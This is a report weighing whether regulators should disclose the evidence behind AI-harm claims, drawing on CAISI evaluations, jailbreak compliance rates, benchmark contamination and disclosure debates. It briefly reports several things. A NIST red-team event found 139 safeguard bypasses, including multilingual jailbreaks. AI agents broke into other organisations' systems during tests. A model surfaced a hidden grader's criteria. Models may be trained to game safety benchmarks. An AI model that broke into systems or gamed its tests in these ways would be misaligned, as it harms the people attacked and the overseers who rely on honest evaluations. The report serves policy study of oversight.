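# Should regulators disclose the evidence behind their claims about AI harms?

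## What regulators claim about AI harms and what lies behind the claims

Government bodies increasingly make public claims that AI systems cause or could cause harm, such as that a hiring tool discriminates, that a chatbot endangers children, or that a language model helps people break into computer networks. Each claim rests on an agency analysis, meaning the tests, data, methods and reasoning the public body used to reach it. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about how much of that analysis the public should see. Some want agencies to publish it by default, some want them to keep it confidential, and others favour disclosure in tiers, with more detail for some readers than for others.

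Regulators' disclosure practices vary as much as opinions about disclosure. In 2025, two governments passed judgement on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In February, the Australian government ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. Stephanie Foster, the head of the Department of Home Affairs, wrote that she had found an unacceptable security risk after "considering threat and risk analysis", according to AFP's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices* (2025). Her stated reason, quoted in Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*, was that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data, which a foreign government could demand in ways that conflict with Australian law. The public notice of the order, the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025), contains the instruction but not the analysis.

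In September the US government also concluded that DeepSeek's models might endanger national security, and it released a report of its tests. CAISI, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

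Outsiders can dispute the American figures and rerun the public benchmarks. In the Australian case, they can read DeepSeek's privacy terms and Chinese law, but they cannot find out what the threat analysis added. The cases differ somewhat, because Australia was deciding what its own staff could install, while the US government was describing a foreign product to the world. The American claim was not disinterested, even though the figures behind it were published. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as showing why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a conclusion about trade policy that benchmarks do not measure.

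### Four kinds of claim

In an enforcement case, a regulator alleges that a company broke the law. In December 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. Such allegations usually rest on complaints from the public and on company documents that the agency used its legal powers to obtain. In a discrimination case, the agency may also test statistically whether a system refuses or flags members of one group more often than members of another. The company created most of this evidence, and the agency adds the comparison and the legal argument. If the company settles, no court hears the evidence.

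Warnings and studies address the public or an industry. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, warned that six Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, that is, training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Their warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is specific about which models each company used and when. Evidence for such a claim would normally be intelligence, or account records and traffic logs that belong to the American developers. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI include none of this evidence. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

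Even so, readers can check some of the details. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Unless DeepSeek had access to the models before their release, either the dates or the list of models must be wrong, and readers can't tell which without seeing the underlying records.

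A finding from a model evaluation describes what a model did in a structured test. In July 2026, for instance, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The evidence for such a finding comes from tests that the testing body runs itself on a model somebody else built. The methods vary considerably in strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes automated question sets marked by another language model, tasks in which a model acts on a simulated computer system, manual probing by experts, and studies of whether people do better at a task with AI than with an internet search. The institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

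A restriction justified on security grounds forbids or limits the use of a system, as the Australian order did. It is usually based on intelligence or a threat assessment that the state owns or has received from an ally. Foster acted on the advice of national security and intelligence agencies, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The Department of Home Affairs says the secretary must consider advice from designated technical authorities before issuing such a direction. Readers therefore know that advisers exist and which framework they work under, which gives some assurance about the procedure but none about the content of the advice.

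### Levels of disclosure

"Publishing the evidence" can mean several things, as a hypothetical case shows. An agency tests a chatbot called Larch and concludes that it helps people who attack computer networks. The testers write 200 malicious requests, 80 for deceptive emails and 120 for intrusion tools. They give Larch each request plainly, then again with the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. A language model grades the answers. Larch helps with 6 of the plain requests and 124 of the jailbroken ones, while a rival chatbot helps with 70 of the jailbroken ones.

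| Level | What the agency publishes | What a reader learns | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | Larch gives dangerous help to attackers | The agency's verdict | Nothing |
| Summary | Under a jailbreak Larch helped with 62% of malicious requests, a rival with 35% | How large the problem is, and that Larch is not alone in it | Whether the verdict fits the figures, with the figures taken on trust |
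| Method | The number and type of requests, the choice of the best of 30 jailbreaks, the marking by a language model | That 62% describes a persistent attacker with a good trick, not an ordinary user | Whether the design supports the claim; with effort, a similar test of one's own |
| Detailed results | Scores by type of request, with and without the jailbreak, and a second marking by experts | That Larch helped with only 3% of plain requests, and with 70 of 80 emails but 54 of 120 intrusion tools; that experts rejected 9 of the 50 successes they marked again | The arithmetic and the margins of error; if the experts' rejections are typical, 62% falls to about 51% |
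| Raw data and test materials | The 200 requests, the jailbreaks and every answer | What Larch actually wrote | The marking of each answer, and the whole result by running the test again |

Readers would interpret the same 62% differently depending on the level of disclosure. A newspaper with only the summary could fairly report that Larch helps with most malicious requests. Anyone with the detailed results would add that it refuses 97% of them when nobody uses a jailbreak. The last level allows the fullest check, but it also puts a working jailbreak into circulation.

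A single document often combines several levels of disclosure. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is among the more open government publications about an AI model. CAISI tabulates the scores of five models on nine benchmarks with margins of error, and lists the hardware, the settings and the computing budget per task. It also gives the formula behind its headline comparison, which places GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The formula assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance of success to be σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. The report does not include the task-by-task results used in the fit, so readers can follow the comparison but cannot recompute it.

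CAISI discloses the least about its tests for the most serious alleged harms. Anyone can obtain most of the mathematics and science questions. For the test of malicious cyber requests, CAISI gives the number of requests (30), the kinds of activity they covered and the number of jailbreaks it tried, but keeps the requests private. It describes its biology test in two sentences, without giving the number of questions, and notes that the test measured whether the model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were accurate. A reader can therefore verify that GLM-5.2 is good at school mathematics, but not that it answers sensitive biology questions more freely than American models do.

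Private tests also affect the company whose model is tested. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. CAISI reported that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private so that no developer could have trained on it. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but it means Z.ai can't rerun the test that contradicts its claim. NIST explains that CAISI's evaluation of a later DeepSeek model, V4, also included two held-out benchmarks among its nine.

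### Who makes the claims, and with what powers

Only some of these bodies are regulators. The FTC is one. It enforces US consumer protection law, including the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and can demand documents and testimony from a company under investigation. It can also order companies to answer questions for a study even when it doesn't suspect a violation, as it did in September 2025 when it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots and their effects on children.

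The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides oversight between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which serve many uses, like those behind ChatGPT. The market surveillance authorities check whether AI systems on the EU market comply with the law. *AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that the AI Office can request information from developers and apply sanctions, and that it has legal guarantees of access to models that its counterparts elsewhere often lack.

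The UK and US governments each have an institute that tests AI models. The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the newest name in October 2026. The institute published its evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 as CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's, and has stopped publishing its research.

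Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study based partly on interviews with 16 experts, found that evaluations were voluntary. CAISI still relies on "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

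### Compelled and volunteered information

Some regulators can compel companies to hand over evidence they would rather keep private, but the law limits what regulators may do with it. US law generally forbids the FTC to release documents it compelled a company to produce in an investigation unless the company consents, although the FTC may use them in court. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes confidentiality duties on the AI Office and the national authorities. As a result, the public usually reads the agency's account of the documents in a complaint or decision, not the documents themselves. A company that dislikes that account cannot respond by refusing the agency's next demand for evidence.

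An institute that tests AI models has to worry that developers will refuse it access. UK AISI says that good testing requires a version of the model without its usual restraints, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. All of this depends on the developer's goodwill, and a developer that resents a published result can offer less access next time. To protect companies' secrets, UK AISI uses code names for each main company and each pre-release test, and keeps need-to-know lists of staff. It also wants to share enough with the companies for them to trust its results without revealing its full testing methodology.

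An institute faces neither constraint when a model has open weights, which anyone can download and run. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, without needing a legal order or Z.ai's consent. This helps explain why CAISI could report so fully on Chinese models. Another reason is that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of them.

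Evaluators can publish results even when developers volunteer the access. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models running without some of their safeguards, a configuration that the public cannot obtain. But NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, without naming the models or giving the results.

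## The case for publishing the evidence by default

Publishing by default means that an agency releases its analysis with its claim unless it can give a specific reason to withhold part of it. Supporters accept that some reasons are good, but they object to officials withholding evidence without having to explain why. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others in complaining that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what advanced AI models can do. The groups were criticising AI companies more than the government, but the complaint applies to any evaluator that doesn't publish its results.

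Two other writers make the case in more detail. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists "should be able to read our reports and form their own views". Jake Taylor, who set up the institute that became CAISI, wants CAISI to publish some of its tests to "let the rest of us check the work" (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Supporters of publication rely on five arguments, which call for somewhat different kinds of disclosure.

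| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Agencies make mistakes. Outsiders catch some of them, but only if they can see the work. | Publish the method and detailed results, and the data where possible. |
| Accountability | Agencies act in the public's name, and officials may want to soften or bury a finding. Nobody can protest about a finding they have never heard of. | Publish every completed analysis, including the awkward ones. |
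| Lessons for companies | Companies want to avoid conduct that regulators punish. A bare verdict does not tell them what that conduct is. | Publish the reasoning that connects the conduct to the harm. |
| Shared knowledge | Rival developers face the same technical problems and cannot easily exchange details in private. | Publish enough detail for a rival to repeat the work. |
| Judging the evaluators | Evaluators vary in skill and independence. A reader who sees only verdicts cannot tell a good evaluator from a bad one. | Publish the evidence and methods behind each verdict. |

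### Errors that outsiders can find

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, accused car lenders of letting dealers charge minority borrowers more. Lenders generally could not record their customers' race, so the bureau estimated it from surnames, addresses and census data. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Whitepaper issued by CFPB* (2014), the bureau had obtained more than $100 million from lenders before it explained this method. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, released in September 2014, explains the method and reports how well it performed on mortgage applicants whose race was known. The bureau also released its code.

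Critics were quick to test the method. A lenders' association paid the consultancy Charles River Associates to study it using more than 8.2 million car loans. According to FI Showroom's *CFPB Methodology Flawed, New Study Concludes* (2014), the consultants found that the method correctly identified African-American borrowers less than a quarter of the time with an 80% probability cut-off, and that it inflated the disparities in what African-Americans paid by 87%. One reason for caution is that the association represented the accused firms. The consultants also tried and failed to reproduce the bureau's measure from its published code, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021), so their figures may partly reflect their own version of it.

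The bureau's paper also didn't explain how the bureau made sure it was comparing similar borrowers, or how large a price gap it counted as discrimination, as the law firm Orrick (2014) noted. Publication didn't settle the dispute, but it gave both sides something specific to argue about, and *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) still draws on the paper. A regulator that accuses an AI credit-scoring system of discrimination will often lack data on borrowers' race too.

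Outsiders can also show that an error matters less than it might seem. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica published data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to support their claim that it was biased. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the journalists had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Their data therefore contained over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, and the correct reoffending rate was 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the tool's rates of false positives and false negatives, which were central to the charge of bias. ProPublica is a newsroom, not a regulator, but outsiders could check an agency's data in the same way. If the data had stayed private, readers would not have known about the mistake or that the main claim held up despite it.

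### A ratio without its base rate

Sometimes a reader needs only a few more numbers to judge a claim. Suppose an agency announces that a chatbot is 12 times more likely than a rival to comply with a malicious request. The rates could be 6% and 0.5%, a difference of 55 per 1,000 requests, or 60% and 5%, a difference of 550. An office choosing software might accept the smaller difference but not the larger.

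The number of trials also matters. If the agency put 20 requests to each chatbot, the ratio of 12 could come from one complying 12 times and its rival once. If the rival had complied once more, the ratio would have been 6. A test that small can't measure a rate of 0.5%, because the lowest rate above zero it can show is 5%. If the true rates were 0.5% and 6%, there would be about a one in four chance that neither chatbot complied with any request, and the agency would have found no difference.

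A standard approximation of the ratio's margin of error takes the ratio's natural logarithm, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n), and converts the two results back from logarithms to give a 95% range. Here n is the number of requests put to each chatbot, and a and b are the numbers with which the two chatbots complied. The approximation is rough when a or b is as low as one.

| Requests put to each chatbot | Rival complied | Accused chatbot complied | Ratio | 95% range for the ratio |
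|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 (5%) | 12 (60%) | 12 | 1.7 to 84 |
| 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 120 (6%) | 12 | 6.3 to 23 |
| 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 1,200 (60%) | 12 | 9.9 to 15 |

Readers can learn how common the behaviour is from a summary that includes both percentages. They need the method to learn how many trials there were, and whether the agency wrote 2,000 different requests or repeated 20 requests 100 times each. If it repeated requests, the true range would be wider than the one in the table. As in the Larch case, readers need the detailed results and the raw answers to resolve doubts about particular types of request, or about what the testers counted as complying. But the agency could publish the two percentages and the number of trials without revealing anything dangerous.

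### Findings that officials may prefer to hold back

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at an event that NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST never published the report. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that the date was January 2025, when the US government was changing hands.

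Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told the magazine *WIRED* that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, so the problem may not be limited to one party. One participant suspected that the report was withheld out of hostility to work on diversity, and another theory is that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or rule out that the report was weak, because they can't read it.

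Similar doubts now surround CAISSI, which has stopped publishing its research. In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to ABC News, some critics fear that the center's findings "could be altered or muted" to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but suspicious readers have no recent reports to check, and members of Congress, including Senator Ted Budd, have asked why the reports stopped. ABC News contrasted the lack of reports with car safety, where the US government crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

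The White House has also kept its framework for testing new models from the public. The framework lets companies submit a model before release so the government can review its hacking abilities for up to 30 days. Officials briefed the major AI companies on it in August 2026 but had no plans to release the details publicly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation*. Senate Democrats called for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents.

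Accountability of this kind needs less detail than error-checking. If NIST had published only the number of successful attacks, the systems attacked and the date, Congress could have asked what the government was doing about the attacks.

### What companies learn from a published case

In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, the chatbot in its app Snapchat. Snap carried out a more thorough review, and the regulator closed the case the following year. ICO (2024) called the investigation "a warning shot for industry". Other companies can learn from a warning that the regulator is watching chatbots, but not what an acceptable risk assessment looks like.

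The full decision, which the ICO published in June 2024, was more useful. It concluded that Snap had met the legal requirements and included detailed commentary. Ruth Boardman, in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, treated it as guidance for any organisation that has to carry out such an assessment. A company trying to comply may learn more from a reasoned account of what passed than from a list of failures. Researchers have studied in several fields whether companies change their behaviour after a regulator publishes.

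### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

Cotra wrote her essay after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Some researchers and industry leaders wanted to slow AI development, and many people were discussing whether outside evaluators could verify companies' commitments. Cotra thinks verification would be useful but is premature. An evaluator can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false, and she thinks companies' claims are too vague when they concern loss of control, the danger that humans become unable to direct or stop AI systems. Evaluators also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on safety benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

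She argues that the industry needs shared safety standards, and that nobody can write them without knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well their efforts work. The first step is therefore to produce more evidence. Investigators should form hypotheses about risk, find inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of what they find as possible. Readers would then have to trust investigators only to report honestly what they saw, rather than to judge hard scientific questions for them.

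Cotra expects publication to help companies learn from one another. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private, so their researchers study each other's public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to copy from. Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the industry. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from speed than company employees do, so she thinks they would strike a different balance between safety and speed. Publication would also expose evaluators to criticism. Having to show their evidence and methods would make it harder for them to hide incompetence and for companies to get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

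Cotra admits that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies insist on removing their intellectual property. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as she can. That may be true of the reasoning, but a reader can't repeat the analysis without the prompts and code.

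Redaction can also make the work worse. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra describes a METR report on risks at several AI companies. The companies could redact what they had supplied, so for months only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all of it. When a wider circle of experts joined the discussion, they raised many points the group had not considered.

### Does the argument apply to governments?

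Cotra is writing about independent investigators who examine companies with their agreement, but her point about judging the evaluators applies more strongly to governments. A company can replace a private evaluator that nobody trusts, but the public can't pick a different regulator, and a regulator's finding can shut a company out of a market. Cotra's readers also have to assume that the evaluator is honest, which they may hesitate to do when a government has a commercial interest in the result, as the United States had when it judged DeepSeek. A government may therefore have to show more of its evidence than METR does to earn the same trust.

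The argument about shared knowledge applies less well to governments. An agency that tests finished models can tell developers which jailbreaks work, but usually not which training methods would have prevented them. Agencies also hold intelligence and documents that others were legally compelled to hand over, and Cotra's essay gives no guidance on publishing either.

The US government has already accepted much of the principle, at least on paper. An executive order of May 2025 tells agencies to publish the data, analyses and models, including source code, behind scientific information that they expect to have a "clear and substantial effect" on important policies or private decisions. A government evaluation that warns buyers off a foreign AI model seems to meet that standard, though the order leaves that judgement to the agency. The Justice Department's *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard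 Science”* lists exceptions for national security, personal privacy and confidential business information. The order also exempts risk models that agencies use to guide enforcement or choose targets, which might have allowed the CFPB to keep its method for estimating race private.

Gretchen Goldman and Barbati-Dajches argue in the medical journal *BMJ* that the order undermines the scientific principles it is supposed to protect. A duty to publish can do damage if officials disregard evidence that can't be published. An agency studying how chatbots affect children may need private conversations that it should never release, and its conclusions could still be sound. Under a policy of publishing by default, the agency should still use those conversations and release its method and totals.

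### Taylor's public tier of tests

Taylor accepts that some government testing will stay classified. The government uses a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", which he calls a good first step. He also wants CAISI to publish a second set of evaluations, beginning with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of AI-generated material. NIST already works with groups of outside experts in these areas.

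The results should be interpretable as well as public. Taylor proposes that the government report what each system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Evaluators often leave out what they didn't measure. At the 2024 NIST event, for example, researchers got Meta's model Llama to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. An English-only test could have produced a reassuring score, and readers would have needed to know which languages the testers had skipped.

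Government agencies could consider the public tests when they buy AI systems. Taylor suggests that they require suppliers to show which limits on a system have been checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. NIST has run a similar scheme for encryption products since 1995. He also wants government engineers to work inside AI companies and test systems during development, as chipmakers measure a wafer at each step instead of waiting until the end. He is wary of a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies, because it would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

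One objection is that adversaries could use published tests to learn what to evade. Taylor answers that cryptographers settled this question decades ago. The algorithms that protect US government systems are public, and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison works better for methods than for test questions. An encryption system stays safe when its algorithm is public because the user keeps a secret key and can change it. A benchmark has no key, so its questions have to stay secret, like those in CAISI's private software test.

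### Who would check the evidence?

Most citizens will never read the evidence an agency publishes, and few could judge whether a biology test measures dangerous knowledge. Supporters of publication argue that it is still useful because journalists, academics and rival experts can assess the evidence for them. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* describes how one independent analyst alerted others to a problem with the biology tests OpenAI had published for its model o1-preview. The analyst concluded that the tests could not show whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. Cotra thinks that researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to speak up.

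The reply is a good one, but intermediaries are slow and have their own interests. The correction to ProPublica's data came three years after publication, and in the meantime a growing number of studies had used the faulty version. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. The lenders who paid for the study of the CFPB's method wanted the method to fail, and a rival AI company would be just as glad to see a competitor's model condemned. Publication also lets other experts check the critics, but only if they take an interest. They may ignore a claim about a local authority's benefits software, even though many would examine one about a famous chatbot.

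Intermediaries also need detailed evidence. A summary gives a statistician little to test, and even the CFPB's release of code omitted steps that the lenders' lawyers wanted to examine. The shortage of qualified readers is probably worst in fields such as biological weapons, where publishing the full test materials would also be most dangerous.

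## The case for keeping the evidence confidential

Supporters of confidentiality start from the fact that an agency can publish a withheld document later but cannot recall a published one. MLCommons, a consortium that writes tests for AI systems, applied this reasoning to its test of how well chatbots resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) explains that the consortium treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the harm it would typically cause.

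Judges, legislators and auditors can still check an agency's claims by reading confidential evidence in private. Supporters of confidentiality object to publishing it because the company under investigation, its rivals and anyone who wants to copy an attack could read it too. Publication may even leave the public worse informed, because the agency will have less evidence for its next claim if publication leads a company to destroy its records or makes a test stop working.

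Most of the interests in secrecy count against only some levels of disclosure, and they last for different lengths of time.

| Interest | What it counts against publishing | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| An open investigation | Method, detailed results and raw data | When the case ends |
| Companies' cooperation | Documents given in confidence, and sometimes even a critical summary | Not while the agency depends on voluntary access |
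| Trade secrets | Raw data, and any detail that reveals how a company builds its model | When rivals can no longer profit from the secret |
| A test's accuracy | Questions, answers and marking rules for particular questions | When the agency retires the test |
| Dangerous details | Test materials and answers, sometimes detailed results | When someone fixes the weakness, or never |
| Candid advice | Drafts and internal memos, but not the final analysis | Gradually, after the decision |
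| Privacy of victims and complainants | Raw data, and results for very small groups | Often not in the person's lifetime |
| Reputation of the accused | The conclusion itself | When the agency has established the facts |

### Evidence in an open case

A company that can read the agency's file during a case learns which theory the agency is pursuing, who has talked to it and what it has failed to find. The company can then delete records, pressure witnesses or prepare a story that fits the known documents. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such dangers could justify secrecy in *National Labor Relations Board v. Robbins Tire and Rubber Company* (1978). Robbins Tire wanted to see witnesses' statements before a hearing on whether it had committed unfair labour practices. The court let the board withhold them at least until the hearing was over, because release would have given the company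 "earlier and greater access" to the board's case.

An AI company can also change its product overnight. If a regulator publishes the prompts that led a companion chatbot to encourage a child to stop eating, the developer can retrain the model, and nobody will be able to reproduce the behaviour. Users benefit from the fix, but the agency still has to prove what the chatbot did before the change. This reason for secrecy largely disappears once investigators have saved the chatbot's answers and secured a copy of the model.

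The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) describes the legal protection for open cases as "temporal in nature", but some cases stay open for many years. In 1993, a court still let the FBI rely on this protection for its inquiry into Jimmy Hoffa's 1975 disappearance.

### Documents that companies volunteer

UK AISI and CAISI depend on developers' goodwill, so an institute that publishes a developer's documents may learn less about that developer's next model. Google DeepMind's safety framework makes confidentiality a condition of sharing information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's aim of telling governments about dangerous models "subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures".

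This argument has no natural limit. A company may resent a critical summary as much as a leaked document, and an institute that wants access to the company's future models always has a reason to be discreet about the current one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes an extreme version in which the public never learns that a review took place. That protects secrets best, but outsiders can't judge whether the developer fixed what the evaluators found. The paper also cites a boundary proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under which a developer could remove material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, dangerous to security or confidential to someone else, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

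Trade secrets are a narrower concern. Evaluators who know what data a model was trained on can infer which dangerous abilities it may have picked up. If they also know the model's standing instructions, they can tell whether it refused a question because it couldn't answer or because the developer had told it not to. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that full disclosure of this information could expose valuable intellectual property and details that attackers could exploit. An agency can usually report that a chatbot helped with 62% of malicious requests without revealing any of this. The secrets may also lose value quickly, because developers replace their models several times a year.

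### Test questions that enter training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If an agency publishes its test questions, later models may memorise the answers, and their scores will partly measure memory instead of ability, a problem researchers call contamination.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check of whether models have memorized test questions. The researchers studied four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further questions from the same test, in order and with correct answers, though none of these questions were in its input. In one programming problem it reproduced the original's misspelling of "example".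 It recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test.

When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. DeepSeek's model had the same chance to memorise HumanEval but recited only 9% of it, and lost 1.5 points on average. So publication doesn't always ruin a test, but it does make the result depend on how carefully each developer filtered its training data, which an agency usually can't see.

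The consequences could be worse for a safety test. If the agency that tested Larch published its 200 malicious requests, the developer could train the chatbot to refuse exactly those. Larch might then refuse all 200 in a second test while still helping anyone who worded a request differently. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, partly because they keep the techniques that raise scores on widely used tests.

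An agency can still publish its scores, the number of questions and a general account of how it marked the answers, but it has to be more careful with the marking rules for particular questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the researchers gave Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro a music task that specified no vocal ranges. When they asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked.

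Publishing sample questions carries some risk too. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions can point a model towards the answers even after a developer has deleted the original questions from its training data. *Measuring what Matters* recommends holding some questions back. An agency could then publish the rest and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A large gap would suggest contamination.

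But keeping test questions private can make a bad test harder to detect. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes how someone could rig a comparison by including only questions that one model answers correctly and its rival gets wrong. Z.ai could raise that suspicion about the private software test on which GLM-5.2 did badly, and CAISI could not fully dispel it without showing somebody the questions.

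### Details that help attackers

MLCommons published an overall grade for each system it tested. It withheld each system's results for each type of harm and attack, and published only the totals for all the systems together. The withheld results would contain no jailbreaks, but an attacker could use them to choose which chatbot to try first and what kind of trick to use. The risk of helping attackers can therefore be a reason to withhold detailed results as well as test materials.

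How long evidence remains dangerous to publish depends on whether anyone can fix the problem it reveals. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block a known jailbreak, and publishing a description of it then does little harm. If the model has open weights, the jailbreak will keep working on copies that people have already downloaded. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may never become safe to publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who withhold hazardous material should immediately record that they have done so and why, and release the material if the risk falls.

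Secrecy can also hamper people who are trying to prevent the harm. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that organisations responding to child sexual exploitation would value seeing each system's results in that category. MLCommons expects to publish these results in future releases. It has accepted a member's condition that they appear only with margins of error, because they are too sensitive to get wrong.

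### Staff, complainants and victims

Officials who expect outsiders to read their drafts may leave out their doubts or discuss them by telephone instead. The final analysis could suffer, and later investigators would find less on paper. The size of this effect is hard to establish because nobody can count the memos that officials chose not to write. Researchers sometimes have to promise secrecy to get frank answers. For *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, Gellhorn (1973) interviewed agency staff and withheld their names to protect confidences. This argument for confidentiality applies to advice and drafts. An agency can still publish finished test results without revealing who argued about them.

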